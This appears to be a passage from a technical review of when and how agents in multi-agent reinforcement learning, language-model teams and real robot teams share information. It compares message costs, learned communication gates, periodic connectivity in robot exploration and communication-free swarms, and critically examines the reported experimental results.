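| Goldman and Zilberstein's rule | Distance at the last exchange | None | Yes, in advance |
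| IC3Net | The sender's own hidden state | None | No |
| ETCNet | The sender's current and last sent messages | None | No |
| Kaman's belief rule | Both agents' beliefs | Eight numbers from each agent at every step | Only if they exchange beliefs |
| Entropy gate | Every agent's entropy | One number from each agent at each contact | Yes, at the contact |
| Xiong and Singh's rule, single-step games | Data and policies from the last exchange | None | Yes |

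Rules that use only the sender's information add little overhead, but they can't account for what the receiver already knows, and the receiver can't tell whether a teammate chose not to send a message or the message was lost. Rules that use common information need no extra messages and keep the agents in agreement about when to share, but they ignore anything an agent has seen since the last exchange. Comparing private information would give the best-informed decision, but the agents would have to send some of the information that the trigger was meant to save them from sending. The entropy gate is a reasonable compromise where contacts are rare and maps are large. On the largest grid, the team merged maps at about 4 of 156 contacts, so exchanging one number per agent avoided most transfers of a 10,000-number map.

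## Experiments with growing teams

Most teams in these experiments had between two and ten agents. A larger team sees more of its surroundings, but each agent receives messages from more teammates. The extra messages add network traffic while the team acts and make learning harder.

### The number of messages

When each of n agents sends its observation directly to every other agent, one exchange takes n(n − 1) messages. Sixteen agents that do this at every step send 240 messages per step, or 24,000 over 100 steps. Sharing every 10 steps reduces the total to 2,400. Adding a hub, a separate computer that collects the observations and returns a snapshot to every agent, reduces each exchange to 2n messages and the total to 320.

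| Agents | Direct, every step | Direct, every 10th step | Through a hub, every 10th step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,200 | 120 | 80 |
| 16 | 24,000 | 2,400 | 320 |
| 64 | 403,200 | 40,320 | 1,280 |

The number of messages grows roughly with the square of the team's size, while a longer period divides it by a constant. A team of 64 would need a period of 168 to send as few messages per step as a team of 16 with a period of 10.

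A longer period also leaves the peak unchanged. With a period of ten steps, the 16 agents send an average of 24 messages per step, but they send all 240 on the same step, so the network needs capacity for 240. Agents can lower this peak by taking turns, as Baumann and Schön's systems did. If each agent still sends once every ten steps but the sends are spread evenly, at most two agents send at once and the peak drops to 30 messages. The average age of a teammate's observation stays at 4.5 steps, but the team never has all 16 observations from the same moment.

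How much a hub reduces communication depends on the network. On a shared radio channel, one transmission reaches everyone in range, so 16 agents can exchange observations directly in 16 transmissions, and a hub would add a seventeenth. Counting messages also leaves out their size. A hub that returns all 16 observations to each agent handles 272 observations per exchange, more than the 240 that agents would send directly. A hub reduces the amount of data only if it condenses the observations, for instance into one estimate of the state.

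A hub does make it easier for everyone to receive the same snapshot. If each message arrives with probability 0.99, all 240 direct messages arrive in only 9% of exchanges, while all 32 messages to and from a hub arrive in 72%. But if the hub breaks down, nobody receives anything, and if it makes a mistake, the whole team acts on it. In a direct exchange, if one agent breaks down, the others lose only its observations.

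### What communication costs a learner

When an agent receives everyone's observations, its input grows with the team. If one observation contains 20 numbers, 16 agents produce 320. Periodic sharing sends this input less often but doesn't make it smaller. A network built for 320 numbers also can't take in a seventeenth agent without changes. IC3Net avoids this by averaging teammates' messages, which keeps the input the same size but hides who sent what.

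Messages can also make the learning signal noisier. Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2025), in *Reducing Variance Caused by Communication in Decentralized Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied teams that communicate only during training. Each agent's critic uses teammates' messages, but its policy doesn't, so execution is communication-free. For each sampled step, the learner changes agent i's policy by an amount proportional to

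gᵢ = Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ, m) × ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ),

where m stands for the teammates' messages and Qᵢ is the critic's estimate of the return. The last factor is the change in the policy's parameters that makes action aᵢ more likely after history hᵢ, so the learner reinforces actions with high estimates more strongly. If gᵢ varies a lot from sample to sample, the learner needs more samples to find the right direction.

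Zhu and colleagues proved that the variance of gᵢ is at least as high with communicating critics as with a centralised critic that sees the joint history and joint action. Agents in these methods usually draw their messages at random from a learned distribution, so the same situation can produce different messages and different estimates. Suppose the centralised critic gives a value of 10, and the communicating critic gives 8 or 12 with equal probability, depending on the message. The average is still 10, but the messages add a variance of 4.

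The proof assumes that the messages carry everything the centralised critic would see, possibly with noise, and that the critics' estimates have converged. An earlier proof, cited by Zhu and colleagues, shows that without messages, a centralised critic's updates vary at least as much as those of a purely local critic. Neither proof shows how much the variance increases or how the increase grows with the team, although each additional teammate adds another random message.

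Zhu and colleagues measured how much the size of the gradient varied between eight training runs on four StarCraft maps and two versions of Traffic Junction, with mixed results. It varied more for IPPO with communicating critics than for MAPPO, which has a centralised critic, on three of the six tasks and less on the other three. It also varied more for GAAC, another communicating method, than for MAPPO on five of the tasks. The theorem describes variation between samples, which isn't quite the same as variation between runs, so this is only a rough test of it.

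To remove part of the noise, the researchers subtract from each estimate a baseline that depends on the messages, and add a term that pulls the policy towards the actions the communicating critic favours. With both changes, the variation fell on all six tasks and win rates rose on all four StarCraft maps. The StarCraft teams have 5 to 11 agents, but the enemies and terrain change along with team size, so these results don't isolate the effect of adding agents.

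### Compressed messages for two to eight agents

Shorter messages reduce the load on the network without requiring agents to share less often. *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) trains agents that choose each message from a learned list of 16. The sender transmits only the entry's number, which takes 4 bits, and a learned gate controls when it sends. The agents search for three to five targets on a 20 × 20 grid with moving obstacles, and each sees a 5 × 5 area. The table gives results for four agents, averaged over eight random seeds.

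| Method | Success rate | Bits per episode | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 13.8% | 0 | 0% |
| Random gate, compressed messages | 22.1% | 1,400 | 39% |
| Fixed schedule | 26.5% | 850 | 59% |
| Full sharing | 35.2% | 2,800 | 100% |
| Learned gate, compressed messages | 38.8% | 800 | 117% |

The fixed schedule is periodic sharing, with a period between 2 and 5 that the researchers chose by search. It closed 59% of the gap with 30% of the bits and did better than a random gate that used more bits. The learned gate did better than full sharing, which again suggests that the full-sharing team had not learned to use all the information it received. A larger network raised that team's success rate only to 36.1%.

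The figure of 2,800 bits for full sharing looks too low. At 4 bits per message, the learned gate's 800 bits are 200 messages, or 50 per agent, so an episode must last at least about 50 steps. Four agents that share at every step would then send at least 200 messages of at most 14 bits each, but a complete observation covers 25 cells. The saving from compression is therefore probably larger than the 71% that Farooq and Iqbal report.

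They then trained teams of other sizes with the same settings. They counted the bits that agents sent, and the last column multiplies this count by the number of teammates who would receive each message if it were broadcast.

| Agents | Success rate | Bits sent per episode | Bits sent per agent | Bits delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.2% | 421 | 210 | 421 |
| 4 | 38.8% | 800 | 200 | 2,399 |
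| 6 | 35.1% | 1,350 | 225 | 6,751 |
| 8 | 31.8% | 2,101 | 263 | 14,706 |

The gate limited how much each agent sent, with agents in the team of eight sending only 25% more than those in the pair, but the total amount delivered still rose 35-fold.

The fall in success from 45.2% to 31.8% is harder to interpret. Eight agents should be able to match two on the same grid, because six could stay out of the way. So the larger teams probably learned worse policies, perhaps because the training settings didn't suit them. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that the list of 16 messages may be too short for a large team. They also suggest that agents' views overlap less as the team grows, but on a grid of fixed size more agents should produce more overlap.

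The experiment didn't include silent or fully sharing teams at the other sizes, so the results can't show whether communication becomes more or less valuable as the team grows. Each team also started training from scratch, so the experiment doesn't test whether agents that learned to communicate in a small team can still do so in a larger one.

Farooq and Iqbal also tested faulty channels. The team kept 85% of its performance when 20% of messages were lost at random, 78% when losses came in bursts, and 85% to 92% when messages were delayed by 50 to 200 milliseconds. If these percentages refer to the four-agent success rate of 38.8%, the team kept about 77% of its gain over the silent team under random loss and 66% under bursts. Bursts also did more harm than scattered losses in the experiments on random loss of observations.

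### Five hundred agents that share while they learn

Benjamin and Abate (2025), in *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control*, simulated 500 agents on a 20 × 20 grid. Mean-field methods simplify large populations by treating all agents as interchangeable. An agent's reward depends on its own position and action and on how the population is spread over the grid (the mean field), not on what any particular teammate does.

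The researchers used six games. Two reward agents for gathering, either anywhere or at whichever of four corners they agree on. The other four reward spreading out over the whole grid, over the four corners, around a ring, or near a popular spot without crowding it.

In the networked populations, each agent communicates with those within a fixed radius. It exchanges three things as it learns:

- **Rewards**, at every step, from which it estimates the population's average reward.
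- **Counts of agents at each location**, at every step, from which it estimates the mean field.
- **Policies**, once per learning cycle. The agent acts for 20 steps, updates its policy and then measures its own reward for another 20 steps to score the new policy. It broadcasts the policy with the score, and adopts its own or a neighbour's at random, with higher scores more likely.

With one communication round per exchange, agents send a policy message about every 41 steps, so they share information periodically during training. These messages are large because the policy network has about 180,000 parameters, compared with 400 numbers for a full set of location counts.

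The policies also take the location counts as input, but agents do not seem to need them during execution, because networked populations did about as well when the researchers replaced this input with zeros. Giving agents without links the true mean field or the true average reward did not help. The benefit therefore comes mainly from copying policies rather than from knowing more about the current state.

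The comparison includes independent agents, which exchange nothing, and a central learner. With the central learner, one agent updates its policy and all the other agents automatically receive the updated policy. The table summarises five training runs per setting.

| Setting | Networked against independent agents | Networked against the central learner |
|---|---|---|
| One communication round | Better in all six games | Better in the four spreading games. In the gathering games, the smaller radii did worse |
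| Ten rounds | Better in all six | Better in all except gathering anywhere |
| Fifty rounds | Better in all six | Better in all except gathering anywhere |
| One round, 90% of links fail | Little change for most radii | The central learner became slower even at gathering anywhere, its best game |

Ten rounds let a good policy reach more distant agents, which helped short-range populations in the gathering games. Fifty rounds gave almost no further improvement and sometimes lowered returns. In the spreading games, populations with a smaller radius generally did better, as sparse networks did in Nisioti and colleagues' experiments, because less copying keeps the agents' policies more varied.

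The networked populations coped well with link failures partly because they had many more links than they needed. Even the smallest radius covers about 90 of the 400 cells around an agent in the middle of the grid. If the population is evenly spread, that agent has more than 100 neighbours, and about 11 can still reach it when 90% of links fail. At the same failure rate, an update from the central learner reaches only about one agent in ten, and the rest have no other way to receive it.

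However, this central learner is a weak baseline. It distributes the policy of one arbitrary agent, regardless of its quality, while networked agents choose among many policies and prefer the better ones. Benjamin and Abate's proof that the networked population should improve faster depends on this difference. A hub that collected all 500 policies and returned the best would have the same advantage, although it would still be a single point of failure. The researchers also kept the population at 500, so their results show that the method works at this size but not how its benefits change as a population grows.

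### Language models that learn when to share

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, trained teams of four language-model agents and tested teams of up to 16 to see whether communication learned in a small team carries over to a larger one. All agents in a team are copies of one small model. Each works on its own copy of the task and chooses when to read its messages and when to send text to one teammate or to all of them. The agents have no assigned roles or fixed schedule, so this is triggered sharing in which they learn when to communicate.

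Every member of a team receives the same reward,

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the team's token allowance used),

where S is 1 if at least one agent solves the task and 0 otherwise. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model generates, so long messages and long reasoning both reduce the reward. During training, eight teams attempt each problem, and the learner reinforces everything that the better teams generated. It doesn't try to work out which agent deserved the credit. As a team grows, each agent has less influence on the shared reward, which makes this signal noisier and gives a reason to train with few agents.

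The researchers used two tasks that differ in whether they require communication. In the pooling task, each agent receives a number between 1 and 99, and at least one agent has to submit the complete sorted list, so no agent can succeed alone. In the search task, each agent explores a copy of the same maze, which has an exit at one of its 27 dead ends. A single agent can find the exit, so messages only help the team avoid searching the same branches twice.

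Four untrained agents solved 1.6% of the pooling problems, and four trained agents solved 93.2%. Agents that learned by imitating successful teams solved 34.9%. The trained agents settled on a protocol in which each broadcasts its number once at the start of the episode, before reading anything. This takes 12 deliveries in a team of four and 240 in a team of 16.

Agents rewarded only for their own correct answer solved just 12.5%. They learned to wait for their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many never sent anything, because an agent's number helps only its teammates. In the search task, individual rewards worked as well as shared ones, because a teammate's report helps an agent find the exit itself.

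The table gives the trained team's lead, in percentage points, at each team size. The lead is measured against agents trained by imitation for pooling, and against the same number of agents that trained alone and never communicate for searching.

| Agents | Lead in pooling | Lead in searching |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.3 | 9.4 |
| 6 | 79.7 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 52.6 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 17.7 | −1.6 |

In pooling, the protocol carried over to larger teams but became less reliable. With eight agents, it succeeded about 55% of the time, while agents trained by imitation almost never succeeded. With 16, all methods performed poorly.

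Under a simple model, the growing number of transfers can't fully explain this decline. If one agent has to collect n − 1 numbers and each transfer succeeds with probability q, it gets the full list with probability qⁿ⁻¹. A 93% success rate with four agents implies a q of about 0.98, and with the same q a team of eight would succeed about 85% of the time. The observed 55% implies a q of about 0.92, so each transfer also became less reliable. Late in training, in 71% of the failures in teams of four, an agent had received every number but put a wrong one in its answer. A longer list gives more chances for such mistakes.

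The lead disappeared in the search task for a different reason. A team of four agents that trained alone found the exit 80.2% of the time. If their attempts are independent, eight such agents should find it about 96% of the time, which leaves almost no room for communication to help. The maze stayed the same size as the team grew, so this experiment doesn't show whether communication would help large teams in a maze that is difficult for them.

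The communicating team's lead also depends on which silent team it is compared with. Jha and colleagues trained another team to search without messages, and it scored 70.3%, about 19 points below the communicating team. But that team began from demonstrations by explorers that did communicate, and its members tended to take the same first door. Agents that learned to search alone from the start did 10 points better than that team, so they are a fairer baseline. After correction for multiple comparisons, the communicating team's lead over them was statistically significant at six agents but not at four.

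Even the communicating team coordinated its first choices no better than chance. Its four agents announced which of three doors they would take before reading any messages, and 40% of these announcements repeated a teammate's choice, the same rate as choosing at random. Later, when the agents had messages to read, they repeated a teammate's choice only 14% of the time. An agreement made in advance could have assigned the first doors, but the researchers gave agents random names in each episode to prevent agreements that depend on names.

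The evidence comes from one training run per condition, two tasks and models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. The repeated tests measure how much one trained team's results vary between attempts, not how much they would vary if training were repeated.

### Language models without training to share

In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave groups of 2 to 100 language-model agents tasks that require them to combine their data. They used three existing models and, unlike Jha and colleagues, did not train the agents to communicate. They told each agent the task, its share of the data and how it could send messages. The 30 tasks fall into three levels. Some need only one agent to collect a result from each of the others, some need exchanges mainly between neighbours, and the hardest may need information from every agent to reach every other. The score is the proportion of agents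 that submit the correct answer, which is stricter than requiring one correct agent per team.

The best of the three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 61.2% in pairs and 18.1% in groups of 100. The table gives its scores by level.

| Agents | Collecting results | Exchanges between neighbours | Information from everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.0% | 61.7% | 36.2% |
| 10 | 68.7% | 28.3% | 10.0% |
| 20 | 65.7% | 29.5% | 5.7% |
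| 50 | 38.1% | 17.4% | 0% |
| 100 | 40.6% | 14.3% | 0% |

Part of this decline came from the amount of data, which grew with the number of agents, rather than from communication. The researchers also gave all the data to a single agent, using GPT-OSS-120B. On the collecting tasks, that agent's score fell from 96.7% with two agents' worth of data to 20.0% with a hundred agents' worth, while the group's score fell from 82.0% to 10.0%. On the hardest tasks, the single agent's score fell from 80.0% with two agents' worth of data to 26.7% with fifty agents' worth, while the group's score fell from 41.0% to 0%.

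Splitting the data therefore hurt performance, but larger problems were also harder for an agent that needed no messages. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because the group scores in this comparison average 61.7% for pairs, while the overall results for the same model give 34.4%.

Agents in large groups often acted on too little information. DeepSeek agents sent about three messages each in pairs and about 14 each in groups of 100. In an analysis of failures, 37% of the runs examined included an agent that answered before hearing from enough teammates. In 29%, agents had all the data but calculated the wrong answer.

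Silo-Bench also offers some evidence about unplanned hubs. On a task that only required finding the largest number, the agents spontaneously sent almost all their messages to one member, which is close to the most efficient arrangement. On the hardest tasks, according to the researchers, such hubs made results worse because they couldn't process everything they received. A hub can therefore fail from overload even when its hardware and links work.

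A network's structure can matter as much as its size. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) kept the model fixed and changed only which agents could talk to each other. In large groups, coordination succeeded more than 90% of the time with a suitable network and less than 30% with an unsuitable one.

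## Robot teams outside simulation

All the teams described so far were simulated, and the experimenter decided which messages arrived. Real robots exchange messages over radios with limited range, which concrete, rock and metal shorten further. Whether two robots can share information therefore depends on where they are. A team that spreads out to explore covers more ground but tends to lose contact.

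### Regaining contact at fixed intervals

*Multi-Robot Coordination with Periodic Connectivity* (Hollinger and Singh, 2010) treats periodic sharing as a constraint on where robots can be. The robots search, survey or cover an area, and at fixed intervals they must be in positions where their radios form a single network. Between those intervals they can go anywhere, as long as they can reconnect by the next one. Their routes are planned rather than learned. Because the routing problem is NP-hard in some cases, the paper uses an algorithm that looks for good routes and whose running time grows linearly with the number of robots.

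They tested it on cooperative search, in simulation and with real robots. It did significantly better than a gradient method that required continual contact. It did about as well as a market-based method, in which robots typically bid for tasks, and needed a fraction of the computation. The first result favours periodic over constant contact, but part of the advantage may come from planning further ahead, since gradient methods usually move each robot in whatever direction looks best at that moment.

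*Multirobot Coordination With Periodic Connectivity* (Hollinger and Singh, 2012) added proofs that planning under periodic connectivity is hard even to approximate, and again included tests on real robots. Later planners have loosened the connection schedule. For example, *Multi-Robot Ergodic Trajectory Optimization with Relaxed Periodic Connectivity* (Liu and Ren, 2025) presents a search method in which robots spend time in each region in proportion to the information there.

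### The cost of a meeting

Sharing information takes extra time if robots have to travel to get back into contact. Suppose a robot explores a 500-metre tunnel at 1 metre per second and can share its map only at the entrance. After each stretch of new tunnel, it returns to the entrance and then drives back to where it stopped. It makes a final return when it has explored the whole tunnel.

| Reports at the entrance | New tunnel between reports | Total time | Share of time spent exploring |
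|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 m | 1,000 s | 50% |
| 2 | 250 m | 1,500 s | 33% |
| 5 | 100 m | 3,000 s | 17% |
| 10 | 50 m | 5,500 s | 9% |

Each extra report adds 500 seconds. Robots that have to attend every meeting can't skip the journey, so a team with period 4 is no longer guaranteed to do as well as one with period 8.

Simulations often leave out the travel robots need to make contact. In Abdelnaby and Leahy's search task, contacts happened at random and required no travel, and in the evacuation problem the robots met where they had to work anyway.

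Rossano, Lim and How (2026), in *Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration With Adaptive Communication Windows*, did include the travel, though only in simulation. Their planned method, MACE, makes most meetings optional:

1. When two robots are in contact, they merge their maps and set a time for the next meeting. They also choose a place that keeps the longer of their two expected journeys as short as possible.
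2. As that time approaches, each robot looks for a route that reaches the meeting place in time and passes unexplored areas on the way.
3. If it finds no such route, it skips the meeting and carries on exploring. After many missed meetings, the next one becomes compulsory.

Three simulated robots explored four maps, with 20 sets of starting positions on each map, and could communicate only in line of sight. Compared with robots that shared information only when they met by chance, MACE cut the average exploration time by 3.1% in a small maze and 1.9% in a tunnel network. The reduction was 10.3% when the researchers added passages to the tunnels, which gave the robots more ways to miss each other, and 8.9% in a large urban area.

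Robots with compulsory meetings usually had the largest map in common, but the team as a whole had explored less because, as in the tunnel example, travelling to meetings took time. The largest saving Rossano and colleagues report is 23%. A trial ended only when all three robots had 99% of the map, so a team that relied on chance meetings could have seen everything and still have to wait for a last encounter. This stopping rule favours methods that arrange meetings.

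### Learning when to reconnect

*IR2* (Tan, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train robots to decide when to separate and when to seek each other out. Each robot estimates how much of its map a teammate lacks, and the path towards that teammate's last known position becomes more attractive as the estimate grows. The reward during training depends partly on the robots' combined map, but during execution each robot has only its own map and whatever it has received from teammates while in contact.

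The researchers compared the learned policy with two planned methods in realistic simulators. In one method, the robots agree on each meeting in advance. In the other, a robot pursues a teammate when the information seems worth the detour. Averaged over three runs with four robots on an indoor map, the learned policy mapped 11.4 cubic metres per metre travelled, compared with 8.5 for pursuit and 5.9 for agreed meetings.

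With only two robots, the learned policy did worse than pursuit in the two larger maps. Tan and colleagues think the robots separated early and then struggled to find each other because they had outdated information about each other's positions. Old information can therefore make the next exchange harder. Models with scheduled snapshots don't include this effect.

They then ran the same policy on three wheeled robots in a cluttered area of 25 by 10 metres, with communication limited to 3 metres. The robots repeatedly lost and regained contact as they explored. The researchers report no exploration times for this test and no comparison with other methods. The area was also too small for long detours, whereas the largest simulated map was 340 metres across.

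*Reinforcement Learning Driven Multi-Robot Exploration via Explicit Communication and Density-Based Frontier Search* (2024) describes a similar trial, in which four small wheeled robots with learned controllers explored a laboratory arena. They merged their maps at communication events, and after 60 steps the four maps combined covered nearly the whole arena. This combined coverage does not show how much each robot knew.

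### Underground exploration

The Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested exploring teams on a much larger scale. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (Rouček, 2021) describes a task in which robots enter an unknown underground site with little human help, look for specified objects, and report what and where they are. The score depends on the number of objects found and the accuracy of the reported positions. A robot that finds an object while out of radio range therefore scores nothing for it until it regains contact, so sharing information matters for the score even if it doesn't help the robots coordinate.

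The teams describe coordination methods that are planned rather than learned, although the robots may use learned components for tasks such as recognising objects. Team MARBLE used a mixed fleet of ground and aerial robots. According to *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021), its robots sent only the differences between maps, because whole maps were too large for the links, and then merged what they received. They shared when a link allowed it rather than at a fixed period. Sending only differences saves bandwidth, but a lost difference leaves a hole in the receiver's map until the sender repeats it, whereas a complete map would repair earlier losses. MARBLE's radio network gave priority to short reconnection times, according to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), an account by the winning team that also describes its rivals.

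Merging maps is also harder in the field than in Rossano and colleagues' simulation, where every robot knows its exact position and the maps fit together directly. Underground, a robot has to estimate its position from its own sensors. If two robots' estimates have drifted apart, the same corridor can appear twice in the merged map.

Another competitor, Team CoSTAR, limited how long a robot could explore without contact. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) reports a test in a limestone mine in which a wheeled robot explored on its own. If it had been out of the base station's range for more than 10 minutes, it retraced its steps until contact returned, which requires only a clock and a record of the route.

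In the worst case, the robot drives straight away from the edge of radio coverage for 10 minutes. It then takes about 10 minutes to get back and another 10 to return to where it left off, so it spends only a third of each half-hour on new ground. By the time it regains contact, the base station's information about it is about 20 minutes old. But an operator who knows the rule can tell that something has gone wrong if the robot hasn't reappeared by then.

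### Swarms that send no messages

Exploring robots need to know what teammates have seen out of their sight. Robots that only have to move together without colliding need much less information from teammates, because their sensors can detect nearby robots directly. Teams with learned controllers have moved this way without messages for several years. In *Learning Vision-based Flight in Drone Swarms by Imitation* (2019), drones learned by imitation to fly as a group from camera images alone, in a hall with motion tracking.

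In *Back to Newton's Laws*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) set a harder task, in which two groups of three drones started on opposite sides of a narrow gate and had to swap places. Each drone had a depth camera and a 21-dollar computer. The researchers trained the controller in a simulator that treats each drone as a point mass, which let them calculate directly how a change in the controller would change the flight. In the real test, all six drones got through the gate and reached their goals. Some waited, some followed others, and some backed away to let others pass, although the training objective contained no reward for cooperation.

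The drones did not communicate with each other, but they relied on an external motion-capture system for their own velocity and the direction of their goals. The comparison with a communicating team took place in simulation, where the drones' success rates and flight times were about the same as those of a planner that relies on messages and global positioning.

Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs*, also did without external positioning. One of their five drones, the leader, has a planned controller and a list of waypoints. The other four don't know the destination or which drone is the leader. They learned with PPO to stay near their neighbours and avoid obstacles, using a laser scanner that detects reflective tape on the other drones. When the leader moves off, its neighbours follow to stay close, and their neighbours follow them,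 so information about the destination passes through the group by indirect communication.

The researchers deliberately didn't reward followers for matching their neighbours' velocity, because a follower that did so would move with the group's average, weakening the effect of a sudden turn by the leader.

In 100 simulated flights through a realistic forest, the team succeeded 72% of the time. Three other methods that don't use messages succeeded 5% to 31% of the time. Choi and colleagues then added or removed followers without retraining. The table gives success rates in simulation.

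| Followers | No obstacles | Gaps of at least 10 m | Gaps of at least 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 4 | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| 6 | 100% | 96% | 88% |
| 8 | 98% | 84% | 56% |
| 10 | 93% | 70% | 46% |

Much of the decline comes from a lack of space. The drones stay at similar heights to keep each other in view, so a larger group spreads sideways. A group with 10 followers is about 4.6 metres wide and barely fits through a 5-metre gap. Exchanging messages wouldn't by itself make the group narrower, but it might help the drones agree to pass in single file.

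The five real drones flew once at each of five sites, two indoors and three outdoors, and never collided. They flew farther apart than in simulation. The average distance from the centre of the group to the farthest drone was between 2.3 and 2.9 metres, compared with 1.4 to 1.6 metres for five simulated drones, though the comparison is rough because the sites differ from the simulated ones. The wider spacing matters because the scanner can't reliably detect a drone more than about 10 metres away, and followers that lose sight of the group have no other way to find it.

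Walking robots can also coordinate without messages. In *Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained up to 512 simulated four-legged robots together and ran the resulting policy on six real ones without further training. Each had a depth camera and its own goal. In five settings, including a forest, a narrow bridge and a gap wide enough for one robot, groups of up to six avoided each other and took turns. Robots that met head-on moved to the right.

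That is a convention, like those in the Prediction Game, and it works because all the robots run the same policy. The real tests didn't include robots with a different policy, which might move to the left.

Other learned swarms do use messages. The six tiny drones in *LEARN* (2025) handle communication on board, along with sensing and planning. In *Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control* (2026), Zhou, Zhu and colleagues flew up to 16 drones indoors and in woodland, and they list the dependence on communication between drones as a limitation. Eight drones exploring an area in two groups covered 97.7% of it, 98.2% when one drone in each group dropped out partway, and 91.1% when one whole group of four dropped out. In this test, a planner assigned the areas and the learned controller handled the flying. The researchers didn't repeat the flights without messages, so the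 results don't show how much the drones needed them.

### What field trials cannot settle

Researchers have hardly tested learned policies on real robots with periodic information sharing. Two laboratory trials with wheeled robots come closest, but neither shared information at a fixed period or compared the team with one that did not communicate. The field tests that shared information at fixed intervals used planned routes rather than learned policies, and the swarms with learned controllers shared nothing in flight.

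Results from a small number of trials can also be largely due to luck. Choi and colleagues' drones succeeded in all five real flights, but a system with a true success rate of only 55% would do the same about 5% of the time. At the 72% success rate from the simulated forest, five successes in a row would happen 19% of the time.

None of these studies reports sending the same robots through the same real site with several different periods. Team CoSTAR's 10-minute limit may have been a good choice, but no matching runs with 5 or 20 minutes exist to show it. Comparing different teams doesn't help, because they had different robots, radios and mapping software. The CERBERUS account lists wheeled, tracked, legged and flying machines among the rival teams' robots, and a team might score higher because its robots were better at climbing over rubble.

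The share of the gap closed would be hard to calculate even with more trials, because to share fully, robots in a tunnel must stay close enough to keep their links. Staying close changes how they explore, so the team's score combines the benefit of sharing with the loss from staying together. A simulator can separate the two by giving a scattered team perfect communication.
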